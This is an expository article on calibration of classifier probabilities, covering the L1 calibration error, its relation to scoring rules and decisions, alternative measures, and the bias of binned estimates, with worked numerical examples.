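# Calibration of Classifier Probabilities: the L1 Calibration Error, Its Estimation and Post-hoc Recalibration

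## What it means for predicted probabilities to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case, such as the text of an email or a set of blood readings, and returns a probability for each class to which the case might belong. With two classes, positive and negative, one number is enough: the score f(X), the probability that case X is positive. The classifier is calibrated if its scores agree with frequencies. Among all the cases with a score of 0.8, 80% are positive; among those with a score of 0.3, 30% are; and the same holds at every other score. If the label Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, the condition reads

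E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left-hand side is the average label of the cases with a given score, which is the fraction of them that are positive. This average, as a function of the score, is the calibration curve C. A classifier is calibrated when its calibration curve is the diagonal.

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. If an email has a score of 0.7, neither outcome, spam or not spam, shows that the score was wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of ten cases that all have a score of 0.7. If seven of them are positive, the scores match the proportion of positives in that group exactly.

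Calibration matters most when someone acts on the score. Suppose a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) show in *Classifier Calibration* that the expected cost is lowest when the user acts only if the probability of a positive exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the costs change, the user can move the threshold without changing the classifier. With miscalibrated scores, this calculation no longer works, and the user has to search for a good threshold each time the costs change.

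As a small worked case, take a spam filter that gives only two scores, and 100 emails that someone has labelled by hand.

| Score | Emails | Spam | Observed frequency | Score minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

If these emails represent the whole population, the calibration curve is 0.75 at a score of 0.9 and 0.30 at a score of 0.2. The filter is overconfident because both scores are closer to 0 or 1 than the corresponding frequencies are. An underconfident filter's scores would be too close to the middle. The L1 calibration error is the average absolute gap between score and frequency, here 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12. Real classifiers can be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, describe a model that predicts 0.6 where the true frequency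 is 0.5 and 0.9 where it is 0.99.

### Reliability diagrams

The spam filter has only two scores, but most classifiers output a continuum, so hardly any two cases share a score and we can't read the calibration curve directly from the data. The usual solution is to group cases with similar scores into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of cases. A reliability diagram then plots the observed frequency in each bin against the mean score. Scores are too high in bins that fall below the diagonal and too low in bins above it.

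Weather forecasters were comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, which sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is close to right. Such comparisons were later plotted as reliability diagrams, for which the usual reference is a 1977 forecasting paper by Murphy and Winkler.

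A reliability diagram can make miscalibrated scores look calibrated if each point is plotted at the centre of its bin, as in early diagrams, instead of at the bin's mean score. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with two bins. Four cases have score 0, and one of them is positive; four have score 1, and three of them are positive. Every score differs from the observed frequency of positives by 0.25, but plotting the points at the bin centres, 0.25 and 0.75, puts them exactly on the diagonal.

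### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the score is a vector of probabilities that sum to one, and several definitions of calibration that are equivalent for two classes no longer are.

- Top-class calibration looks only at the largest entry. Among the cases whose largest entry is 0.6, the class with that entry is the true one 60% of the time.
- Class-wise calibration takes each class in turn. Among the cases with 0.3 for class 2, 30% belong to class 2, and likewise for every class and value.
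- Full calibration concerns the whole vector. Among the cases with the vector (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the three classes occur with exactly those frequencies.

The names for these notions vary between papers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) called the top-class version "perfect calibration", although it is a weak requirement. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) sets out which notions imply which. Full calibration implies both of the others, and neither of those implies the other.

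*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows how much the weaker notions of calibration can miss. The classifier in the example outputs one of six probability vectors, each equally often.

| Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | True frequencies of classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0%, 70%, 30% |
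| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 70%, 0%, 30% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 50%, 40%, 10% |

The largest score is always 0.6, and the class that has it occurs 60% of the time on average, so top-class calibration holds. Class-wise calibration also holds. For example, class 1 has the score 0.1 in the top two rows, where its frequencies are 20% and 0%, which average to 10%. The other scores work out in the same way. Both conditions hold even though none of the six vectors is correct, because each condition pools rows whose errors cancel.

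Whether a weaker notion of calibration is enough depends on the use. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose classifier gives 0.9 to "no creature" and the remaining 0.1 to either "person" or "animal". A check of only the top class treats the two outputs as identical, though the car should perhaps behave differently. The weaker notions are more practical to check, because full calibration requires enough data to cover a whole space of probability vectors. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) points out that each weaker notion reduces to a yes-or-no event, such as "the top class was right", so the two-class tools apply unchanged.

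### Scoring rules, calibration error and refinement error

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A scoring rule applies to individual predictions, but its average over many cases contains a calibration error. The two most common rules are the log loss and the Brier score. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the class that occurred. If the classifier gives an email a 0.9 probability of being spam, the loss is 0.11 if the email is spam and 2.30 if it is not. The loss is infinite when the classifier gives the true class a probability of zero. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference (f(X) − Y)². With more than two classes, the score is the sum of the squared differences over all classes. Applying this sum to two classes gives twice (f(X) − Y)².

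Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected loss is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the reported probability p, and it is zero when p = q. With the absolute loss |p − Y|, by contrast, a forecaster who knows that q = 0.7 minimizes the expected loss by exaggerating and reporting 1.

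The same identity yields the decomposition. Apply it to each group of cases with a common score, put the calibration curve C in place of q, and average over the groups:

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The term (f(X) − C)² gives a squared version of the calibration error. The remaining term, E[C(1 − C)], is the refinement error, which is small when the scores sort the cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative. For the log loss, the calibration term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the refinement term is the entropy of C. This idea also came from meteorology. Sanders split the Brier score in two in 1963, and a decade later Murphy separated out the part that depends only on how common the event is. In 1983, DeGroot and Fienberg showed that the split into calibration and refinement holds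 for proper scoring rules in general.

In the spam filter example, the calibration error and the refinement error add up to the mean Brier score. Of the 40 emails at 0.9, the 30 spam messages have a squared error of 0.01 each and the other 10 have 0.81 each, for a total of 8.4. Of the 60 at 0.2, the 18 spam messages have a squared error of 0.64 each and the other 42 have 0.04 each, for a total of 13.2. The mean Brier score is therefore 21.6/100 = 0.216. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015 and the refinement error is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.201, so their sum is also 0.216.

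Most of the loss here is refinement error, which calibration alone does not measure. A filter that gave every email the score 0.48, the overall share of spam, would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish spam from other email. Its Brier score would be 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, worse than that of the overconfident filter. Many calibrated classifiers exist. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that, for any summary of the input, however crude, a classifier that reports the true class frequencies given that summary is calibrated.

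### Recalibration and its three data sets

Replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.2 with 0.30 would remove the calibration error of 0.015 but leave the refinement error at 0.201, because the new scores separate the emails into the same groups. A function g that makes such replacements is a recalibrator. Its only input is the score, so it cannot reduce the refinement error, but it can increase it by merging scores that corresponded to different frequencies.

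The developer first trains the classifier f on a training set and then leaves it fixed. Next, the developer computes the scores on a separate calibration set of labelled cases and fits g to predict the labels from them. The developer then uses a third set, the test set, to measure how good the corrected scores g(f(X)) are. An experiment gives another reason to make calibration a separate stage. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked both errors while a neural network trained on images, and found that they reach their lowest points at different times. Stopping training where the total loss is lowest therefore minimizes neither error.

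The training set cannot also serve as the calibration set because the classifier has already fitted its labels. A large network may classify nearly every training case correctly, which makes even extreme scores on those cases look justified. A recalibrator fitted to them would preserve the network's overconfidence or increase it.

The calibration set also cannot be used as the test set. If the owner of the spam filter had chosen 0.75 and 0.30 by looking at the 100 emails in the table, the gap on those same emails would be zero by construction, whatever the true frequencies were. Any fitted curve partly follows the chance fluctuations in its own data, and new cases are needed to measure how much.

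All this assumes that the three sets and the later cases come from the same distribution. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted recalibrators on ordinary photographs and tested them on heavily corrupted ones. For one network, EVA, the recalibrated scores were worse calibrated than the raw scores.

Holding out cases for calibration leaves fewer for training the classifier. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, note that a change in performance after recalibration may partly reflect the smaller training set. Out-of-fold predictions reduce this problem. In the tabular experiments of *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), eight models each trained on seven eighths of the data and predicted the remaining eighth, and the pooled predictions formed the calibration set. The researchers had already used these predictions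 to choose the models' settings, so the calibration set was not fully independent of the models. They accepted this to save data and still found substantial gains on the test set.

### Which classifiers are miscalibrated

The types of classifier thought to be poorly calibrated have changed more than once. In 2005 they included boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the last. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that boosting pushes scores away from 0 and 1, while naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent, pushes them towards 0 and 1. It also found that the neural networks of the time were well calibrated.

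Twelve years later Guo and colleagues found the opposite for deep networks. On a set of small images in 100 classes, the average top score of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average top score was well above its accuracy. Calibration tended to be worse in networks that were deeper, wider or less strongly regularized. They argue that once a network classifies almost all its training cases correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss rose.

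Hekler and colleagues found that newer image models are systematically underconfident. They compared three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE (the usual binned estimate of the L1 calibration error) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. A recalibrator with a single parameter reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so it removed more of ConvNeXt's error and left it with the lower ECE. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as the usual direction of error in neural networks, and Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which well-calibrated pretrained models became miscalibrated during fine-tuning.

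On tabular data, the strongest current classifiers often need little correction. Manokhin and Grønhaug compared 21 classifiers on two-class problems. Three of the best by log loss seldom gained from recalibration: TabICL, a network pretrained for tabular data, and the boosting methods CatBoost and Explainable Boosting Machine. This differs from the results of earlier boosting studies, which used AdaBoost. Modern boosting methods usually minimise the log loss, whereas AdaBoost uses an exponential loss. The change of loss cannot fully explain the difference, because *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil, 2012) reports that boosting full trees with log loss gave poor probabilities. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN, another pretrained network for tables, to numerical features from image and text models. TabPFN had the best average rank on both log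 loss and the binned estimate, but recalibration still lowered both measures.

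## The L1 calibration error and what it leaves out

For a two-class classifier, the L1 calibration error is

E|f(X) − C|,

where C is the calibration curve and the average runs over the whole population. On a reliability diagram, it is the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal, weighted by the share of cases at each score. Theoretical papers such as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) call this population quantity the expected calibration error or ECE, a name that applied papers usually give to its binned estimate.

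As an example, take a classifier that gives only three scores.

| Score | Share of cases | True frequency | Gap | Share × gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

The fifth column adds up to an L1 error of 0.07, so the scores are off by 7 percentage points on average. The last column adds up to a squared error of 0.011.

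### Squared, L2 and Kullback–Leibler versions

Other calibration errors average a different function of the score and the true frequency. The L2 error is the square root of the squared error. The Kullback–Leibler version averages

C log(C / f(X)) + (1 − C) log((1 − C) / (1 − f(X))).

| Version | Value in the example | Part due to the 0.9 scores |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.070 | 57% |
| Squared | 0.011 | 73% |
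| L2 | 0.105 | 73% (before taking the root) |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.037 | 83% |

The squared and Kullback–Leibler versions give more weight to large gaps, and the Kullback–Leibler version is also very sensitive to gaps at scores near 0 and 1. If a classifier gives a score of 1 to cases that are positive 99% of the time, the gap adds 0.01 per case to the L1 error but makes the Kullback–Leibler version infinite.

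The L1 and squared calibration errors can rank classifiers differently. A classifier whose probabilities are off by 0.1 everywhere has an L1 error of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.01. One that is off by 0.5 on a tenth of cases and calibrated elsewhere has a lower L1 error, 0.05, but a higher squared error, 0.025.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the L1 error, unlike the squared and Kullback–Leibler versions, is not the calibration term of any proper scoring rule. The calibration term of a proper rule is the gap between a concave curve and its tangent. Wherever the curve is smooth, this gap shrinks faster than |f(X) − C| as the score approaches the true frequency. To produce the L1 error, the curve would need a corner at every score, but a concave curve is smooth almost everywhere.

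With k classes, the usual L1 error adds up the gaps for all the entries of the score vector:

E|f₁(X) − C₁| + … + E|fₖ(X) − Cₖ|.

When the probabilities for two classes are written as a vector, the L1 calibration error is twice the binary value. If the score is (0.6, 0.4) and the true frequencies are (0.5, 0.5), the gap is 0.1 in each entry, so the L1 error is 0.2. The largest possible value rises from 1 to 2. The name "L2" is ambiguous too: Berta and colleagues use it for the average Euclidean length of f(X) − C, which is not the root of the average squared length.

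### Probability units and decisions

The L1 error is popular partly because it is in units of probability. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, call it the most interpretable of the versions above and relate it to the total variation distance, which is usually defined as the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. For two yes-or-no variables with probabilities a and b of a yes, this distance is |a − b|.

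Ciosek and colleagues instead state in their appendix that |a − b| is twice the total variation distance. But the formula they give there defines the distance as the largest difference in expected value over all functions with values between −1 and 1. That difference is 2|a − b|, so |a − b| is half the distance. Under the usual definition, the two are equal.

Gopalan and Hu show that the L1 error is the total variation distance between the distribution of scores paired with true labels and that of scores paired with simulated labels, which are positive with probability f(X). In the example, the event "the score is 0.6 or 0.9 and the label is negative" has probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.21 with true labels and 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14 with simulated ones. The difference is 0.07, and no event has a larger difference.

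The L1 error also limits how far a user can misjudge the value of an action. Suppose the utility of an action depends on the label and lies between 0 and 1. The expected utility computed from the score then differs from the true one by |f(X) − C| times the gap between the utilities for the two labels. That gap is at most 1, so the difference is at most |f(X) − C|, and its average over all cases is at most the L1 error.

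The loss from choosing the wrong action can be twice as large, because the user may overrate the chosen action and underrate a better one. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the calibration decision loss as the most that any user with utilities between 0 and 1 could gain from calibrating the scores. Gopalan and Hu show that this loss lies between the square of the L1 error and twice the L1 error, and that both bounds are attainable up to small terms. If every score is 0.5 and the true frequency is 0.5 + ε, a user who is paid 1 for a correct guess and guesses "negative" when the score is 0.5 loses 2ε. If the scores are spread evenly and each is too high by ε, the worst loss is about ε², because the errors change decisions only for scores just above a threshold.

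For a choice between two actions, the factor of two disappears if a false alarm has loss τ and a miss has loss 1 − τ. The user should act when the true frequency C is at least τ. Relying on the score f(X) leads to the wrong choice only if τ lies between f(X) and C, and the extra loss is then |C − τ|, which is at most |f(X) − C|. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, conclude that the extra expected loss is at most the L1 error.

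The actual loss is often much lower than the bound. If τ is 0.8, the user in the example wrongly acts on the cases with a score of 0.9, whose true frequency is 0.7. The resulting loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, compared with the bound of 0.07. If τ is 0.4, the miscalibration causes no loss.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

The L1 error measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. Berta and colleagues split it into two parts, one for overconfidence and one for underconfidence. Let s be +1 if the score is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below, so that s indicates the class the classifier favours. The classifier is overconfident at a score if s(f(X) − C) is positive, meaning that the favoured class is less frequent than the score implies, and underconfident if it is negative.

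Any number a satisfies |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). Setting a = s(f(X) − C) and averaging gives

E|f(X) − C| = E[max(s(f(X) − C), 0)] + E[max(s(C − f(X)), 0)].

The first term on the right measures overconfidence and the second underconfidence. The split assumes no case has a score of exactly 0.5, where the classifier favours neither class. With more than two classes, the split applies to the top class against the rest.

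The error of 0.07 in the example is all overconfidence. The *CalArena* model is overconfident at a score of 0.6, where the true frequency is 0.5, and underconfident at 0.9, where the true frequency is 0.99. If half the cases have each score, the overconfidence is 0.05 and the underconfidence is 0.045, so the L1 error is 0.095. Subtracting the overall share of positives from the mean score would give only 0.005, because the two errors nearly cancel.

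### A constant score has zero error

A classifier that gives every case in the three-score example a score of 0.39, the overall share of positives, has an L1 error of zero, as does the spam filter that always gives 0.48. Anyone choosing between classifiers by L1 error alone would prefer the first classifier to the one in the example.

It can also lead to worse decisions. If τ is 0.45, the original scores lead the user to act on the cases with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, which is right because their true frequencies, 0.5 and 0.7, both exceed τ. With a constant score of 0.39, the user never acts, which adds 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.065 to the average loss per case. The bounds on decision loss compare a classifier only with recalibrated versions of its own scores, so they do not cover the loss from failing to separate the cases.

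### Tiny changes in the scores

The L1 error can jump when the scores barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always negative and the other always positive. A classifier that gives both a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 0.499 for the negative input and 0.501 for the positive one, the L1 error becomes 0.499.

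The jump occurs because the calibration curve depends on which cases share a score. When both inputs score 0.5, they form one group, half of which is positive. After the change, they form two groups, with positive frequencies of 0 and 1. Rounding the scores to two decimals would bring the error back to zero. Błasiok and colleagues argue that something similar may often happen with neural networks, because they tend to give every input a slightly different score. They argue that the L1 error is then likely to exaggerate how far the network is from being calibrated.

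They propose measuring the distance from calibration instead. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier:

min over calibrated g of E|f(X) − g(X)|.

In the two-input example the distance is at most 0.001, because moving both scores back to 0.5 calibrates the classifier. The distance never changes by more than the average change in the scores, so it is continuous in the scores. It is also never larger than the L1 error, because replacing every score with its value on the calibration curve gives a calibrated classifier, and the average change is the L1 error.

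The new classifier g may depend on the whole input, not only the score, so scores and labels alone do not determine the distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove this with two populations that have the same inputs and scores.

| Input | Share of cases | Score | True probability, population A | True probability, population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
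| 3 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In both populations, 40% of the cases with a score of 0.6 are positive, as are 60% of those with a score of 0.4, so the L1 error is 0.2. In population A, swapping the scores of inputs 1 and 4 makes the classifier calibrated. This changes a fifth of the scores by 0.2, so the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier is at most 0.04. In population B, the nearest calibrated classifier gives every case a score of 0.5, at a distance of 0.1.

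*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that, even with access to the inputs, computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard in general. It also proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

A common substitute is the smooth calibration error, which needs only scores and labels. It is the largest value of E[w(f(X))(Y − f(X))] over functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the score does. Without the limit on how fast w can change, it would equal the L1 error. In the two-input example, w can differ by at most 0.002 between the scores 0.499 and 0.501, so the smooth error is about 0.0005.

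### Reasons to keep the L1 error

Scores with a small distance from calibration can still lead a user to bad decisions. Rossellini and colleagues consider an input X that is 1 in 75% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a label always equal to X. A constant score of 0.75 is calibrated. Lowering the score slightly when X is 1 and raising it slightly when X is 0 keeps the distance from calibration close to zero, but a user with a threshold of 0.75 then acts on all the negative cases and none of the positive ones. The user's expected loss is 3/8, although the scores contain enough information to reduce it to zero. The L1 error also jumps from zero to about 3/8, so in this example the jump corresponds to a real loss.

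Rossellini and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 simulated datasets, in which they fitted logistic regressions to relationships that the model often could not represent. When the L1 error was small, there was little to gain from recalibrating the scores before making decisions. The distance from calibration was only loosely related to this potential gain.

Adding noise to the scores can restore some protection. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, describe a guarantee for users who randomly shift each score a little before acting on it, so that a decision doesn't depend entirely on which side of a threshold the score falls. However, the bound on these users' loss is proportional to the square root of the smooth error, so a smooth error of 0.0001 gives a bound on the order of 0.01. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full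 Swap Regret* (2026) shows that the square root is necessary, and proposes a new measure meant to be easy to estimate while still limiting decision losses.

Rossellini and colleagues suggest a compromise, the cutoff calibration error, which sums the signed gaps over each range of scores and takes the largest absolute total. For the *CalArena* model it would be 0.05, because a range that covers both scores lets their errors cancel. A user who acts above a threshold could gain at most twice the cutoff error from any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order. The L1 error gives a stronger guarantee, since it also covers recalibrations that reorder the scores, but Rossellini and colleagues consider the weaker one more realistic, as few people would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

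The L1 error is also useful for studying recalibration because it is the average amount by which a perfect recalibrator would change the scores. The main argument against it is that it is hard to estimate from data.

### Opposite errors at the same score

The calibration curve averages over all cases with a given score, so errors in different groups can cancel. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the population as a whole but not for patients with a certain medical history. If these patients are a small part of the data, their miscalibration has little effect on the overall error.

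In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) study the gap for each input, E[Y − f(X) | X = x], instead of the gap for each score. They simulated 10,000 cases in three clusters. In the first cluster the true log odds equalled the logit of the score, in the second they were 1 higher, and in the third they were 1 lower. At a score of 0.5, the true probabilities in the three clusters are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.27. If the clusters are equally common at that score, the average is 0.50 and the score adds nothing to the L1 error. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly calibrated, while the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large errors.

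Their method searches for such groups without needing them specified in advance. It learns a representation of the inputs that places cases with similar errors close together, then averages Y − f(X) over neighbouring cases. In the simulation, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true gaps. They also applied it to twelve large language models on four benchmarks. In many settings the errors varied with the input, but some combinations of model and benchmark had mostly the same bias across inputs.

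The refinement error of the Brier score includes the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same classifier score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this variance the grouping loss and find it in modern image and language networks, notably when the test data differ from the training data. In the three-cluster example, the grouping loss at a score of 0.5 is (0 + 0.23² + 0.23²)/3, or about 0.035, even though the calibration error there is zero.

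A recalibrator that uses only the score cannot remove these errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead corrected each score using the estimated gap for similar inputs. When the errors varied strongly between groups, this reduced calibration error within groups in regions where temperature scaling and isotonic regression were less effective. Another approach, multicalibration, requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, but someone has to choose the subgroups in advance.

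## Estimating the L1 error with bins

The binned estimate of the L1 error uses the same bins as a reliability diagram. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, gave the usual procedure for two classes:

1. Compute the classifier's scores on n labelled test cases.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins.
3. In each bin, compute the mean score and the observed frequency of positives.
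4. Multiply the absolute gap between the two by the bin's share of the cases, and add up the results.

Equal-width bins and equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of cases, can give considerably different estimates, as a test set of eight cases shows.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

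With two bins, the calculation is as follows.

| Bin | Cases | Mean score | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| Equal width, 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| Equal mass, lower four | 4 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| Equal mass, upper four | 4 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The binned estimate is 0.175 with equal-width bins and 0.10 with equal-mass bins.

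For classifiers with many classes, Guo and colleagues apply the same steps to the highest-scoring (top) class and its score, so the observed frequency in a bin is the classifier's accuracy there. This version estimates only the top-class error. A class-wise version repeats the steps for each class and averages the results.

Both papers also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. It depends heavily on bins with few cases. A bin whose only case has a score of 0.3 has a gap of 0.3 or 0.7, however good the classifier is.

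Researchers mostly choose the number of bins by habit. Naeini and colleagues used ten. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice, and *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* describes the number as typically arbitrary. Some applied researchers now also report other measures. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) uses 15 equal-mass bins, which avoids empty bins, and adds the Brier score and a calibration slope that needs no bins. It also computes the estimate separately for each held-out part of the data, because pooling would let scores that are too high in one part cancel scores that are too low in another.

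### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose one bin contains equal numbers of cases with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and the true frequencies at these scores are 0.35 and 0.65. Every score is off by 0.10, so the L1 error is 0.10. But the mean score and the overall frequency are both 0.50, so the binned estimate approaches zero as the test set grows. A bin boundary at 0.5 would separate the two groups, and the estimate would then approach 0.10.

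The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. With unlimited data, the binned error therefore can't exceed the true calibration error, though it can be smaller. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves this and, for any choice of bins, constructs a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

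Errors cancel only if a bin contains gaps of both signs. If the scores are too high throughout a bin, the mean gap has the same size as the mean absolute gap, so cancellation does not lower the L1 estimate. If a strongly overconfident classifier's calibration curve crosses the diagonal once, cancellation can therefore occur in only one bin. Cancellation is a greater concern after recalibration, when the remaining gaps are small and may change sign several times.

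Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an extreme example for the squared error, in which the gap switches between +c and −c and completes m cycles over the range of scores. The true squared error is c², but the binned version with B bins is at most c²B/m. With c = 0.2, 25 cycles and ten bins, the true error is 0.04 and the binned error is at most 0.016. They expect the curves of standard classifiers to be much smoother than this.

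Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden error in an image network that they had recalibrated with two-parameter Platt scaling. They measured the L2 error on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The estimate was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. This rise alone is not conclusive, because chance also makes measured gaps larger as the bins get smaller.

### Gaps that arise by chance

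A perfectly calibrated classifier has an L1 error of zero, but its binned estimate is usually positive. If its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we put 1,500 test cases into 15 equal-mass bins of 100, a bin will seldom contain exactly the expected number of positives, just as 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. The estimate uses the absolute value of each bin's deviation, so deviations in different bins cannot cancel.

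The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. In a bin with m cases and a true frequency near p, the observed frequency minus the mean score has mean zero and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). The difference is approximately normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

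0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/m).

With 100 cases per bin, this is 0.040 in the middle bin and 0.014 in the first and last. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over all scores from 0 to 1 is π/8, or about 0.39, so the expected binned estimate is

0.80 × 0.39/√100 ≈ 0.031.

With 150,000 cases, each bin has 10,000 and the expected estimate falls to 0.0031. For evenly spread scores, this expected value is about 0.31√(B/n). The bias is smaller when most scores are close to 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) is small there.

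The bias also shrinks as the true gap grows, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of the gap. The same normal approximation gives these values for a bin of 100 cases with a frequency near 0.5.

| True gap | Expected measured gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

A classifier with a true L1 error of 0.02 has almost the same binned estimate as a calibrated one. The estimate's bias is therefore most harmful when we compare recalibrated classifiers, whose true errors are all small.

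Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern for the L2 error in simulations with 15 equal-width bins. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. With 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be 2 percentage points too high.

### Choosing the number of bins

More bins leave less room for cancellation but put fewer cases in each bin, which increases the chance gaps. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove bounds on both effects. For equal-width bins, the expected distance between the binned estimate and the L1 error is at most

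(1 + L)/B + √(2B log 2/n),

where L is the steepest slope that the calibration curve can have.

The first term bounds the error from cancellation. The gap between score and true frequency changes at most 1 + L times as fast as the score. If the gap changes sign within a bin of width 1/B, its size anywhere in that bin is at most (1 + L)/B, so cancellation can reduce the binned error by at most that amount. The second term bounds the error from chance.

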